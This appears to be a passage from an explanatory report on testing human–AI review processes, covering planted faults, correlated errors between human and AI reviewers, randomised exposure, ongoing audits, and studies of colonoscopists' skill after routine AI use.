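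Planted faults give a much clearer answer with less work, because each of the 200 cases tests whether the process catches a fault. If the organisation concluded that errors were correlated whenever ten or more planted faults passed, it would be wrong about 8% of the time in either situation. It would need to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them before they did harm.

#### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

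A test with planted faults is useful only if reviewers miss those faults, both individually and together, about as often as they miss real ones. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. If Litvak had only inserted mistakes and not deleted information, the systems' merged lists would have included every error, and the test would not have shown that the systems can all miss the same error.

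A fault can also be much harder for one kind of reviewer to find than for another. In their ICML paper, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. An organisation that planted only flaws of this kind would underestimate what its human reviewers contribute.

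A partial check on whether the planted faults are too easy for the AI uses the real faults that the person found in unexposed review. In the running example, the AI also finds 85% of these real faults if errors are uncorrelated and about 90% if the correlation is 0.3. If it finds 99% of the planted faults that the person found, the planted faults are probably too easy for it. Similar percentages for real and planted faults would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the check doesn't cover real faults that the person missed.

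Faults discovered later in past cases, such as interval cancers, are real, but they overrepresent the kinds of fault that eventually become visible. Testing with a mixture of past misses and several kinds of newly planted faults is therefore safer than using either alone.

Planting faults could also make ordinary performance look better than it is, because people tend to find more of what they see more often. Adding 200 faults to the running example raises the share of faulty cases from 1% to about 3%. Planting 20 faults in each of ten rounds would reduce this effect.

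A low catch rate can also have more than one cause. Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that whether people catch planted errors depends on their effort as well as their ability. As an AI becomes more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, so people have less reason to check carefully even if they still can. Repeating the test under standard conditions, with a reward for accuracy, can help separate the causes. People who have stopped trying may need better incentives or clearer responsibility, while people who have lost the skill need practice.

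### A test in five steps

First, the person and the AI each review the same set of cases, including some with known faults, and the organisation stores both verdicts before either reviewer sees the other's. Human reviewers should also record any AI tools they used on their own, since someone who has consulted a similar model has already been exposed to judgments like the AI reviewer's.

The organisation can then use the formula given earlier to estimate the miss rates and the error correlation separately for each important kind of fault. An average correlation of 0.3 could come from one kind of fault that the reviewers miss independently and another that they almost always miss together.

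Next, the organisation should randomise who sees the AI's output. Comparing cases reviewed with and without the output shows how often correct advice fixes people's mistakes and how often wrong advice misleads them. If it lets people choose when to use the AI, they may use it mostly on hard cases, which would make the AI look less helpful than it is.

People do not always follow the rule they are assigned. At ICML, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a language model, but so did 22.5% of those under the ban. The difference in use was therefore 69 percentage points instead of 100, which would shrink any measured effect by almost a third. Kim and colleagues used a program that detects AI-written text to estimate that people had written 52% of reviews without AI under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy, which suggests an even smaller difference.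 These programs often mistake AI-polished human text for AI writing, so the estimates are rough. Still, the policy's near-zero effect on scores is weaker evidence about exposure than it first appears.

The fourth step is to compare designs at equal human labour. In the running example with correlated errors, the confirmation tree needs 10,880 human judgments and AI-as-advisor needs 10,000, so a fair test would give the advised group time for another 880 judgments.

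After choosing a design, the organisation should keep auditing a random sample of agreed cases. A single audit of 1,000 cases reveals little, but ten such audits in the running example would find three or four faults on average if errors are uncorrelated, and about eight if the correlation is 0.3. Audits can also reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The auditor needs more time or better information than the original reviewers had, or a different method, because another quick look at the same evidence may miss the same faults.

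Auditing more of the cases the AI nearly flagged would probably find faults sooner. But an audit that leaves out cases with low AI scores will never find the faults in the cases the AI was most confident about passing.

### Using disagreement when nobody knows the right answer

Some of these steps need cases with known answers, which journals rarely have. Gans proposes that journals randomly vary who receives the AI's report and compare how often two reviewers disagree when neither, one or both have it. Journals could then compare policies without knowing any manuscript's true quality.

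As a simplified example, suppose reviewers recommend either acceptance or rejection, and their errors are uncorrelated unless both have the report. If two reviewers have error rates a and b, and at most one of them has the report, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

| Who has the report | Observed disagreement | What the journal can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | Each reviewer errs 30% of the time without the report |
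| One | 38% | A reviewer with the report errs 20% of the time |
| Both | 16% | Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 |

The last row follows because two reviewers with 20% error rates would disagree on 32% of papers if their errors were uncorrelated. These two disagree on only 16%, so they often err on the same papers. Both are wrong on 12% of papers, compared with 6% when only one has the report and 9% when neither does. Disagreement is lowest when both have the report, but the journal is then most likely to receive two wrong recommendations.

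These inferences depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers without the report make uncorrelated errors. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the same 42% disagreement would imply an error rate of 37%, not 30%. Reviewers' private use of chatbots could easily create such a correlation. Disagreement also cannot reveal faults that every reviewer misses with or without the report, so a journal would still benefit from planting some faults.

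### Why the results expire

A test's results apply only to the AI, the group of people and the mixture of cases tested. A new model may catch more faults overall but miss more of the faults that people also miss. If the organisation has stored verdicts that people gave without seeing the AI's output, it can run the new model on the same cases and calculate the correlation between the model's errors and people's errors without asking anyone to review the cases again. This works for parallel designs, but a design in which people see the AI's output needs a new experiment, because they may respond differently to the new model. The old cases are also unsuitable if the new model was trained on them.

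Human reviewers change too. The quotations that helped Google DeepMind's raters stopped helping once the raters had more practice. Reviewers can also lose skills they no longer use, which matters most when the AI fails or is unavailable.

#### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to examinations without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

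The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests the heavier workload could have reduced detection.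 He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

The patients before and after the change also differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors looked for growths while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many they find. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which might partly reflect unusually high results before the centres introduced AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

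A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3% after its removal, and nearly all of the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations.

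The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their study is limited because some less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. Together, the studies give an organisation good reason to monitor unaided performance, but they do not establish that AI makes experienced reviewers less skilled.

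#### When the comparison group gets worse

If using AI weakens doctors' unaided work, a trial can overstate the AI's benefit. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it. The AI seems to add about three percentage points, but both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

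To guard against this problem, an organisation can measure performance before introducing the AI and keep some reviewers who never use it. It should also report the absolute miss rate alongside the gain over unaided review. In an example from Heydari, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit therefore grows from 10 points to 15, even though people using it perform worse than before.

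#### How past work changes the best next design

The way people work with an AI affects what they learn, so the workflow they use first can change which workflow is best later. Heydari cites a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better than a control group while they had it, but worse after it was taken away. An interface that used the same model for guided tutoring largely avoided this loss.

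Average accuracy can hide such changes. In an example from Heydari, two learning histories leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68%, but the best workflow to use next differs because one group can catch more of the AI's failures. If an AI fails on 30 of 100 cases, one person might get 25 of those 30 right and 43 of the other 70, while another gets 10 and 58. Both are right on 68 cases, but the first person is much more useful as a check on the AI.

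Heydari also models an organisation whose work has three stages, each with its own AI and human specialist. A case succeeds only if all three stages are correct. Four cases arrive in each period, but the organisation has time to review only one stage of one case. A review may correct the current case and improve the specialist, and a successful correction may also improve the AI. Each AI is right 60% of the time at the start, so only about 22% of cases succeed without review.

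| How the organisation assigns reviews | Successful cases over 30 periods, after costs and discounting |
|---|---|
| At random among the stages | 26.3 |
| Best schedule fixed in advance | 26.6 |
| Best policy that responds to what people and AIs have learned | 29.2 |

Which stage to review next depends on what earlier reviews achieved. Suppose 20 periods remain and one specialist has become highly skilled, while the other two stages have not improved. If that specialist's AI is still at 60% accuracy, the next review should go to that specialist's stage. If the AI has already reached 75%, the review should go to one of the other stages. A simple rule that picks the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaks ties in favour of the most capable specialist, achieves almost all of the gain. The rule stops reviews when they are no longer worthwhile.

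This is a calculation with assumed learning rates, not evidence from a real organisation. Reviewers in the model never forget, so the model does not test the kind of skill loss that the Polish study suggests. The modelled organisation also knows everyone's current ability without measuring it. Almost all the advantage over a fixed schedule disappears if reviews do not improve the AI, so the result matters most where human corrections are used to improve it.

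Heydari proposes randomising twice to test whether reviewers' history matters in practice. An organisation could randomly assign some reviewers to AI-first work and others to independent review for several months, then randomly divide each group between the two designs. If AI-first works better for one group and independent review for the other, the earlier workflow has changed which design is best. The organisation would also need to test reviewers occasionally without the AI to see which abilities had changed. These tests take time, and because they give reviewers practice, running them often may slow the loss of skill they are meant to measure.
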